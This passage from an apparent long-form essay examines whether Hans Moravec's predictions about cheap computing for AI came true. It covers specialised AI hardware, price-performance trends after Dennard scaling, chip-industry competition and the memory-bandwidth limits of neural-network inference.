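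The Lisp machine companies had other problems, so their failure isn't a clean test of special hardware. Symbolics signed ten-year leases on offices it didn't need, and once shipped unfinished computers to record the sales. DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded many of Symbolics' customers, cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. After years of exaggerated promises, customers also turned against expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to problems such as fraud detection. Knight told Phillips that Symbolics would probably have struggled even with better management, which is plausible given how quickly ordinary processors were improving.

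Moravec saw the same pattern in robotics, where researchers kept trying to build cheap special-purpose supercomputers for vision. Getting the hardware and software to work took about five years. If ordinary computers double in power every 18 to 24 months, they improve between sixfold and tenfold in that time. A special machine designed to be ten times better than the ordinary computers available when work starts therefore has little or no advantage left when it is ready.

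The Connection Machine, made by Thinking Machines, was an especially large attempt of this kind. A handful of AI laboratories received the CM-2 model, which ran Moravec's program only twice as fast as his desktop computer did. The program suited the machine badly because it had to keep realigning two separate grids of data. The CM-2 was very good at calculations that fitted its grid, such as engineering simulations, but Moravec reported that others had the same trouble and that AI laboratories hardly used their machines. A later model, the CM-5, had a more flexible network and would have suited AI better, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars, and Moravec knew of no AI project that could afford one. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994.

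Duch's example of fast machines that achieved little is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1981 and aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. It is less informative about hardware than the Lisp machines are. The explanations Phillips collected for its failure are excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research centre in Japan, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm. None of these shows that cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the project's machines, as they did those earlier ones.

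GPUs, the special hardware that later succeeded in AI, had a mass market of video-game players behind them. Lisp chips had nothing comparable.

### Who did get the fastest machines

Computer chess avoided the standstill because companies paid for the hardware. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored chess programs after 1960 because a winning program brought free advertising worth millions of dollars. According to Moravec, some programs ran on Control Data and Cray supercomputers that the makers were testing before shipping them to nuclear weapons laboratories. The Cray-1 of 1976 ran at 150 MIPS, about 230 times as fast as the PDP-10s in ordinary AI laboratories.

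The first full chess program ran on an IBM 704 in 1958 and played terribly. Over the next forty years, the number of move sequences programs could explore rose about ten-million-fold, and Deep Blue beat the world champion. Speed mattered more for some games than for others. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which also ran on an IBM 704, learned well enough to beat a Connecticut champion.

Special hardware also worked in chess. Deep Blue had 256 chips whose design went back to Belle, a chess computer that Ken Thompson built at AT&T's Bell Labs in the 1970s. The rules of chess don't change, so a chip for finding legal moves stays useful for decades. IBM also did not have to sell Deep Blue, while Symbolics needed thousands of customers for its machines.

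Oil companies and intelligence agencies also had regular access to the largest computers. They used these machines to search seismic data for oil and to analyse satellite images, and the results were valuable enough to justify the cost. Moravec believed that AI was doing unusually well in this work, but much of it was secret, so his claim is hard to check.

For everyone else the standstill ended around 1990, when a low-end personal computer offered 1 MIPS for $1,000. Researchers already had their own machines and had little to gain from cheaper ones, and Moravec wrote that there was "no need to go any lower". From then on, better hardware meant a faster computer for the same money, and the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year. Computers had been improving quickly all along, but AI programs gained only when their developers kept up their spending on each machine or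 a sponsor paid.

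## Has computing kept getting cheaper as fast as the argument assumed?

After AI laboratories stopped cutting their spending on each computer, around 1990, how much more computing they could use depended on how fast its price fell. Moravec thought the yearly doubling of the late 1990s might even speed up, because he saw hints in his graph of "further contractions in time scale".

The fall in the price of computing slowed sharply for ordinary processors in the mid-2000s and less sharply for graphics chips about a decade later. AI chips have improved faster again since 2023, with performance per dollar doubling about every 1.7 years, but that is still much slower than doubling every year.

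### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, engineers made chips faster by making transistors smaller. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why this worked so well. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge needed to switch it) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second.

If engineers cut every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by 30%, its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to about 0.5, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Multiplying these three factors gives about half the old power. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many, each 40% faster, without getting any hotter.

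This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004, according to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023). Transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage with every generation. At a constant voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses about as much power as the old one in half the area, so the chip gives off about twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds (the number of cycles a processor runs each second). Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff* that clock speeds have been flat since 2004.

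Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Eight cores can do eight times the work of one if the job splits into eight independent parts, but a program that must run its steps in order gains almost nothing. Moravec had expected chips with many processors and predicted that they would reach more than 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. He did not discuss what would happen if each processor improved much more slowly.

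Transistors also stopped getting cheaper. Moore's original 1965 observation was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor, though the usual version of Moore's law leaves out price. According to industry figures that Constantin cites, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen back to about its 2005 level. Newer chips can still hold more transistors, but buyers have to pay for the extra ones.

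### What the measurements found

Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at the usual rate and found the data "a real mess". The two best sources were the theoretical speeds of GPUs listed on Wikipedia and a collection of test results from PassMark, a company that makes a popular benchmark. Both suggested that computing now took about twelve years to become ten times cheaper, compared with about four over the previous couple of decades. In doubling times, that is a change from 1.2 years to 3.6. Grace called the finding tentative, partly because many actual prices were lower than the older trends predicted, even though progress seemed to have slowed.

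Coyle and Hampton used better data, taking scores from SPEC, an industry body that tests computers on real applications. SPEC's speed scores measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and its rate scores measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores raise rate scores much more than speed scores. Coyle and Hampton linked successive editions of the tests through machines that appeared in more than one, matched the processors to their prices, and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015. For GPUs, they used theoretical peak speeds from Epoch AI's data instead.

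The table converts their results into the number of years it took for performance per dollar to double.

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many tasks at once (integer arithmetic) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| CPU, one task at a time (integer arithmetic) | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| CPU, average of four tests | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| GPU, 32-bit arithmetic | – | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

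(Coyle and Hampton print their rates as percentages, but they are changes in base-10 logarithms. The 19.5 they give for CPUs in 2000–2005 means that performance per dollar rose by 57% a year.)

The 21-year average is a poor summary because one of the four tests raises it so much. Without that test, the average is just under eight years. The test measures single tasks with floating-point arithmetic, for which the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and other demanding uses may have pushed up the price of chips that do such tasks well. SPEC also tests mostly high-end servers, so the results may not hold for home computers.

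Coyle and Hampton say the slowdown came mainly after 2015. That fits their figures for how many tasks a processor can handle, but their figures for the price of computing show a larger slowdown after 2005, when Dennard scaling ended.

Even the same data can produce different doubling times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) says that GPU speed per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, and cites the Epoch AI research from which Coyle and Hampton took their GPU data. That figure comes from fitting one straight trend to the whole period. Coyle and Hampton allow the slope to change in 2015, and find a doubling time of 2.1 years before then and 3.7 years after.

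### What the average AI dollar buys

The studies above count each chip model once, however many people bought it. Epoch AI instead estimated what buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025:

> performance per dollar = total performance of the chips sold ÷ total spent on them

The calculation covers 24 AI chips, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores the same as one that does 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers.

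By this measure, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Hardly any of the improvement came before mid-2024. In the second quarter of that year, 70% of spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, whose price had barely changed. Buyers then switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which accounted for almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, compared with a gain of only 23% from 2023 to 2024.

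So Moravec's yearly doubling did return for about eighteen months. But the 49% trend depends mostly on one change of hardware generation, and the interval reflects only how far twelve quarters of data scatter around the trend line. If the next generation is late or expensive, the average could easily fall outside that interval.

### Why the estimates differ

Number format greatly affects measured price-performance. Our World in Data's price-performance chart uses 32-bit numbers, although AI developers now usually train models with shorter ones, which chips process faster. Epoch AI's average for late 2025 works out to 44 trillion operations per second per $1,000 if each operation counts as 32-bit, and 175 trillion if it counts as 8-bit. Someone who counted every operation equally, regardless of bit length, would find faster progress than Epoch AI does.

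The answer also depends on whether one looks at the best chip or the average purchase. Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices that chip at what Google paid its manufacturing partners, so an outside customer would have got less performance per dollar.

Chip prices are uncertain because most AI chips have no official list price. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid when each chip started shipping in volume. For every chip except the H100 and H200, it then keeps that estimate fixed, so it misses any later price changes.

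Many AI companies rent their chips, and rental prices have moved quite differently from purchase prices. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Such a fall would be expected as a chip ages. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price then rose by almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 an hour to $2.35 in March 2026.

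Advertised prices can hide such a change. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which includes them, stayed at about $2.80 over the same months. Providers rarely change the posted price of chips they rent out on demand, so when demand jumped, the chips sold out. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

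A month later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows that the newest chips have also become more expensive to rent, with their median on-demand price rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that rise is probably due to more powerful models being added to the list.

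A company renewing a one-year H100 contract in the spring of 2026 therefore paid more for computing than it would have the previous autumn. Epoch AI's purchase data stop at the end of 2025, before most of this increase. Purchase prices may rise too. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that starts in February 2027.

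### Did Moravec's hardware arrive on time?

Moravec put the computers available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. Assuming that $1,000 bought that much is slightly generous, because he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that Apple's iBook laptop, released the following year, did a little more than 500 MIPS for $1,600. He thought a human brain was equivalent to 100 million MIPS, which is 200,000 times as much, or between 17 and 18 doublings. On these figures, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2016 at 12 months per doubling, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months. These dates are a little earlier than those counted from the 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997.

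Moravec himself expected a $1,000 machine to reach that level in the 2020s, not 2016, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he put the date at about 2030. Starting from 1998, that date requires a doubling only every 22 months, so it allowed for a much slower pace than the one he described.

One of his older forecasts was too cautious. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second by 2020 or 2030. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2020 for $1,499, has a top speed of about 35 trillion operations per second, based on Our World in Data's yearly total for the card.

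The more recent RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 105 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since Moravec's essay appeared in 1998, so the card costs about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. If one floating-point operation counts as one instruction, the card does 105 million MIPS, and Moravec's hardware arrived well within his deadline. The average doubling time since 1998 would then be about 18 months.

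The RTX 5090's figure is hard to compare with Moravec's MIPS figures because it is a theoretical maximum for one kind of arithmetic. The test suites behind Moravec's figures tested a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic, as he told Hanson and his other critics. If a program achieves 30–50% of the card's maximum, as large training runs typically do, the card is one or two doublings short of the target. A program whose steps depend on one another might achieve less than a hundredth of the maximum.

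Ordinary processors are a closer comparison. Moravec counted one point on SPEC's 1992 test as 1 MIPS, and Coyle and Hampton convert their scores to the scale of the 1992 tests. If $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1998 and that amount doubled yearly until 2000, it bought 2,000 MIPS in 2000. On the most favourable of Coyle and Hampton's tests, performance per dollar then rose about 530-fold by 2022, to roughly 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of what Moravec expected. For integer programs that run one task at a time, it rose only 22-fold, to about 44,000 MIPS. These figures are rough because they combine the price of a whole computer in 1998 with the price of processors alone after 2000, but that difference is too small to explain a hundredfold shortfall.

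Memory has fallen even further behind. Moravec observed that computers had always come with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about one three-thousandth of that. Moravec warned that machines with little memory for their speed "seem fast, but unnecessarily limited to small programs".

Moravec was roughly right about when a cheap machine would reach 100 trillion operations per second, but wrong that the doubling time would stay at a year or shrink further. He also expected a general-purpose computer that would speed up every kind of program, but the forecast came true only for work that splits into many identical calculations, such as the retinal edge detection he started from.

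## Does competition make computer hardware improve faster?

Moravec thought computers were getting cheaper so quickly because the industry had become large and competitive. But size and competition can work against each other.

In a large market, a company can spread the cost of research over many sales. If a chip costs $1 billion to design, the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells a million, but only $10 when it sells a hundred million. Competition gives companies a reason to improve their chips, because they could lose customers to a firm with better or cheaper ones. A large market and competition don't always occur together. A monopolist can have an enormous market and no rivals, and twenty small firms can compete fiercely even though none of them can afford the $1 billion design.

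### Why rivals might help or hurt

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the dispute to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the early 1940s that companies innovate for the high profits a new product earns before others catch up. If rivals copy the product at once and push its price down to the cost of making it, the company never recovers its research spending and has less money for the next project.

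Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from innovating than a newcomer, because a new product replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of $80 million a year from its current chip and could earn $100 million from a better one. The better chip would add only $20 million a year to its profits, but a newcomer who could use the chip to take over the market would gain the full $100 million, and could therefore justify a much larger research budget.

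But the newcomer may not take over the whole market. If both firms would survive and earn $40 million a year each, the monopolist would lose $60 million a year by letting the newcomer get the better chip first. That is more than the $40 million the newcomer would gain, so the monopolist has the stronger reason to invest. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). When two firms have equally good technology, tough competition leaves both with thin profits, which gives each a strong reason to pull ahead. When one firm is behind, tough competition discourages it from trying to catch up, because doing so would earn it only those thin profits.

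The overall effect depends on whether competing firms are more often level or one is more often ahead. When competition is weak, a firm that falls behind soon catches up, and then neither firm tries hard to innovate. Somewhat more competition pushes both to innovate more. When competition is fierce, one firm is usually ahead, and further competition mainly discourages the other from innovating. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, forming an upside-down U.

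Aghion and colleagues found this shape among 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%, after subtracting the cost of capital. Since successful innovation can itself weaken competition, they also looked at policy changes, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

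Later results vary by country. Hashmi found that more competition went with less innovation in American data, while Beneito and colleagues found the opposite in Spain. Griffith, who worked on the 2005 study, and Van Reenen judge that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and the relationship is more often positive than negative.

Intel's profit margins in the 1990s were far above 5%. If the British curve applied to chips, a stronger rival should have made Intel innovate faster.

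### Intel without AMD

Even a chipmaker without rivals competes with the chips it has already sold, because processors hardly wear out. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older computer. Someone who already owns a working PC will buy another only if it is sufficiently better, so the chipmaker still has to improve on what it sold a few years earlier.

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, built this into a model of Intel and its main rival AMD, which together sold 95% of PC processors. They used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, performance, production costs, market shares and research spending, and surveys of which processors households already owned.

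In the model, each firm chooses a price and a research budget every quarter. More research raises the chance that its chip will improve by a fixed step. Improving is easier for a firm that is behind, because it can learn from the leader. Consumers compare the chips on sale with the one they own and with the better, cheaper ones they expect later. Goettler and Gordon adjusted the model until its averages were close to the real ones, and then simulated a world in which AMD had never existed.

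Without AMD, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2% faster, but its prices would have been 50% higher and buyers would have lost about $12 billion a year overall. Intel could have charged more for each upgrade, so it would have had more reason to make chips worth upgrading to.

The gain in speed is small. Processor performance doubled about every 21 months in this period, and 4.2% faster progress would have shortened this to about 20 months. Even at the faster rate, Intel would have needed roughly 24 years to make up for its higher price in performance per dollar. Without a competitor, Intel would also have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as the two firms together in the simulated duopoly.

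Goettler and Gordon also simulated a planner who sets prices and research for the benefit of buyers and firms together. The planner would have spent $6.7 billion a quarter on research, and chips would have improved 45% faster than they did with both firms competing. Neither market structure came close to this, because buyers get most of the benefit of better chips and firms don't take all of it into account.

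AMD had accused Intel of keeping it out of part of the market, for example by rewarding PC makers that used only Intel's processors. Intel paid $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle these claims. In the simulations, progress was fastest when Intel had half the market to itself, 4.8% faster than in the ordinary duopoly. Buyers did best when AMD was absent from 40% of the market, though they gained little.

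Other assumptions reverse the result. If enough first-time buyers enter the market, a monopolist can sell to them without worrying much about upgrades, and two rivals innovate faster than it does. This may well apply to today's AI chips, since most buyers are adding computing power rather than replacing old machines. The result also depends on how easily firms can copy each other. Intel and AMD licensed many of each other's technologies, so neither could stay far ahead for long. In simulations of two equally capable firms, making it moderately harder to learn from the leader caused the pair to innovate up to 11% faster than a monopolist, but if the follower could learn nothing, it eventually gave up.

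Zhao (2022), a dissertation, modelled the same industry but also let firms choose when to release new versions. Average investment in that model was 12.4% lower without AMD. Nobody can observe the industry without AMD, so the estimated direction of the effect on investment depends on the model. The prediction of higher prices is more plausible, because buyers would have had no other supplier.

### From a dozen hard-disk makers to three

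About a dozen companies made hard disks in the mid-1990s, and after twenty years of mergers and failures only three remained. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) used this history to estimate how far regulators should let such an industry shrink.

They worked out each firm's costs and profits from prices and market shares. They then estimated the cost of upgrading a factory or buying a competitor, based on how often firms did each and how much they stood to gain. For example, if firms rarely merge even when a merger would be very profitable, merging must be expensive. They could then use these costs to simulate the industry under different merger rules.

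A firm's incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of firms went from one to three, and then mostly levelled off. In simulations reported in slides for a 2019 talk by Igami and Uetake, firms made about 45 innovations when there was no limit on mergers. They made 49 when regulators blocked mergers once three firms were left, which is close to regulators' actual practice, and 50 when regulators blocked them once six were left.

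These numbers don't settle whether competition determines how fast hardware improves. "Innovation" here means that one firm improves its production relative to the rest of the industry. The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk also doubled about every 12 months, which is the hard-disk equivalent of Moore's law. Igami and Uetake took that trend as given in their 2016 draft, so their simulations leave out the kind of progress that mattered most to buyers.

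Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, studied hard disks. In 2012 the industry went from five firms to three, when Seagate took over Samsung's hard-disk business, Western Digital took over Hitachi's, and Toshiba bought some of Hitachi's production. They used companies that made solid-state and flash storage to estimate what would have happened without these deals.

After the mergers, the disk makers spent more on research but obtained fewer patents. Bennato and colleagues think the drop mostly reflects less duplication and fewer patents meant only to block rivals. Seagate and Toshiba released more new models, but Western Digital released fewer, perhaps because regulators had made it run Hitachi's business separately for years.

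On average, the price of storage showed no clear change, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% margin of error runs from prices 56% lower than they would have been to prices about 25% higher, so a substantial effect in either direction is possible. The comparison firms are also imperfect, because solid-state drives were replacing hard disks in laptops at the time. If that threat kept the three disk makers working hard, three firms might not be enough competition in an industry whose product has no substitute.

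### Who paid for Moore's law?

The evidence on scale is more direct, because research spending shows how much effort it took to keep hardware improving. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues explain that they got this number by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, leaving out work that probably had nothing to do with semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of male graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. From 1971 to 2014 this estimate rose 18-fold, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year. The increase ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending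 on which spending they included.

Moore's law continued only because companies kept spending more on research. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, then by 2014 an industry with the same research effort as in 1971 would have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip, instead of two.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes the claim that ideas have become "harder" to find. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors in the same space, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did, and we would expect it to take more people. The objection to the wording is reasonable, but companies still had to pay for those additional people.

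Chipmakers could pay for better chips because their market kept growing. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) describes a cycle in which better chips attract more buyers, whose money pays for still better chips. The number of PCs sold grew by an average of 9% a year from 2000 to 2010. Intel spent $183 billion on research and new factories over about a decade, which no company could have recovered by selling a few thousand machines. The makers of Lisp computers had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

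A growing market was not enough to keep prices falling at the old pace, though. PC sales were still rising in the years after 2005, when the price of computing on ordinary processors began to fall more slowly because engineers had lost the easy gains from Dennard scaling.

Some of the growing research effort was probably wasted, because rivals often solve the same problem separately. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues also consider a case in which useful effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Their example adjustment reduces the 18-fold increase to about 9-fold, which is still large. Rivalry can therefore make each advance more expensive while also pushing companies to pursue it.

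### Rivals with a shared timetable

Chipmakers reduced this waste by planning together. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, silicon wafers and test equipment. Chipmakers buy most of these from other companies, and a delay in one can hold up the rest.

In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought engineers from competing companies together with suppliers and researchers to draw up a common plan. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the plan became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It set targets up to fifteen years ahead for the size of the features on a chip, and listed the tools needed to reach them and the problems that still had no known solution. The last edition came out in 2016.

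With a roadmap, a supplier could start developing a machine years before anyone ordered it, expecting several customers to want it at about the same time. Researchers could see which obstacles needed work first. Companies still competed on their designs and to reach the next generation first, and the published dates gave them a schedule to beat.

As a result, Moore's law became partly a target, and Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling as one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the steady pace came from competition, because companies that follow the same timetable and buy from the same suppliers would improve at similar speeds even if they put little competitive pressure on one another.

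The Intel study also can't show whether manufacturing technology would have advanced as quickly with only one major customer. Goettler and Gordon mention that progress in processors depends partly on equipment suppliers, but they assume that this contribution stays constant. Their simulation therefore shows only what Intel might have done with the manufacturing technology available.

### Why so few leading chipmakers remain

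Moravec welcomed the billion-dollar chip factory because he thought it would help firms compete on cost. By the time Thompson and Spanuth wrote, a factory cost about $7 billion, and designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production cost roughly another $7 billion. Around 2000, 25 companies made the most advanced chips. By 2018, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still investing enough to keep up.

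A rough example shows why this can happen in a growing market. Suppose a new generation costs $14 billion and lasts three years, and a company can spend a quarter of its sales on it. The company then needs sales of almost $19 billion a year, so a $75 billion market can support four such companies. If the cost of a generation doubles while the market grows by half, the market can support only three, each larger than before and with fewer rivals.

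As each new generation required more investment, fewer firms could afford it, so scale and rivalry, which Moravec treated as one advantage, began to diverge. Thompson and Spanuth also warn that the cycle of growth can reverse. If chips improve more slowly, people buy fewer new ones, and manufacturers have less money to improve them further.

More competition remains than the number of factory owners suggests, because many companies design chips without making them. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 and later turned to TSMC to make its most advanced processors, which let it challenge Intel without paying for a new factory every few years. TSMC combines the orders of many competing designers, giving them a scale that very few could afford alone. But they depend on very few manufacturers, and competition between designers does little to limit what a manufacturer can charge.

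### Faster progress or lower prices?

Studies of actual changes in competition are no more conclusive than the simulations. Griffith and Van Reenen call the evidence from antitrust cases thin. They report that Watzinger and colleagues found a substantial rise in innovation after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. Kang, however, found that members of American cartels innovated more while the cartels operated than after prosecutors ended them. Kang argues that the extra profits gave them more money for research, much as Schumpeter would have expected.

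Moravec thought competition had helped cut the doubling time for computing power from two years to one. None of the hardware studies suggests an effect nearly that large, although none compares an industry of dozens of firms with one of only a few. The case for industry size is stronger, at least as a requirement for progress, because somebody had to pay for the additional researchers. The best-supported benefit of competition is lower prices.

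Lower prices still matter for AI. When performance doubles every 21 months at the same price, a 50% price increase sets buyers back by about a year. Goettler and Gordon reached a similar figure by another method, finding that buyers' gains from AMD's presence were worth roughly one year of innovation. But the delay grows as progress slows. After 2015, ordinary processors took about six years to double their performance per dollar on Coyle and Hampton's most favourable measure. At that pace, the same price increase would set buyers back by three and a half years.

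## Which hardware improvements can AI use?

A faster or cheaper computer helps AI only if AI programs can use it, as Moravec found with the CM-2. It is easier to build useful hardware for current AI because almost all of its work is one operation, matrix multiplication. Chips that multiply matrices faster therefore help AI, provided the numbers reach them quickly enough. Most other improvements help much less.

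### One small layer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is one of the parameters that training adjusts, and adds up the results. The table shows a layer with two inputs and three neurons, processing two examples.

| Neuron | Weights | Output for inputs 4 and 5 | Output for inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
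| A | 2 and 1 | 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |
| B | 0 and 3 | 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15 | 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6 |
| C | 3 and −1 | 3 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 7 | 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 |

Calculating all six outputs means multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. No output depends on another, so six processors could each calculate one at the same time. A layer with 4,096 neurons that handles 4,096 tokens at once has almost 17 million independent outputs, enough to keep thousands of processors busy.

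The layers have to run in order, because each one takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. When every layer contains millions of separate sums, many processors can still work on a layer at once. Extra processors would be idle in a program that makes a long chain of decisions, each depending on the last.

### Moving data can take longer than calculating

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. The small layer has six weights, and each is used in one multiplication and one addition per example. With one example, the chip fetches six weights and performs 12 operations. With two examples, it still fetches six weights but performs 24 operations. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte of data moved.

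An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Its top speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so it can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a program performs fewer operations than that per byte, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

Multiplying two square matrices with N rows each takes about 2N³ operations and involves 3N² numbers, counting the result. At two bytes per number, that is N/3 operations per byte. With N = 4,096, the ratio is nearly 1,400 operations per byte, and the H100 can run close to full speed. With N = 300, it is only 100, which limits the chip to a third of its peak.

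Training and reading a user's prompt both have high intensity because thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together. Writing the answer has lower intensity, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*, because a language model produces one token at a time and each depends on all the tokens before it. For every new token, the chip has to go through all the weights again.

The weights of the 10-billion-parameter model described earlier take up 20 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. For each token, an H100 takes 6 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.02 milliseconds to do the calculations. A 500-token answer therefore takes about three seconds, although the calculations alone would take a hundredth of a second. Doubling the chip's FLOP/s would not noticeably shorten the wait.

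AI companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for many answers. But every conversation has its own stored record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which the chip has to read for each new token and can't share between users.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through the case of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, running on 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. For 100 simultaneous users with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, its formulas give these times:

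| Stage | Calculating | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing the answers | 30 milliseconds | 918 milliseconds |

Better software recovers some of the lost time. While the chips are generating answers for one group of users, they can use their idle arithmetic units to process prompts for the next. A small model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this second technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

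The times in the table assume that everything runs at its rated speed. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes time spent passing data between chips.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so they have to be split across several chips that exchange data. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory. If two chips each hold half of a layer's neurons, each needs the other's outputs before it can start on the next layer. If the chips were faster but the links between them weren't, each chip would finish its half sooner and then wait for the other's outputs to arrive.

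Memory has improved along with arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before the first data arrive has not improved. Some upgrades mainly improve memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, so it can write answers up to 43% faster, a gain that FLOP/s per dollar does not measure.

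### From video games to neural networks

Video games need fast arithmetic and fast memory, since a graphics chip has to fetch colours and surface patterns for millions of pixels in every frame. The gaming cards used to train AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, could each read about 190 gigabytes per second from their memory, compared with around 20 for a desktop processor of the time.

The first graphics chips could only perform a fixed series of drawing steps. In the early 2000s manufacturers began to let game developers write short programs for effects such as lighting, and scientists realised they could use these programs for other calculations. They had to store their data as if it were an image, have the chip "draw" the answer, and read the result back from the picture. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites attempts from 2004 onwards to run neural networks on graphics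 chips.

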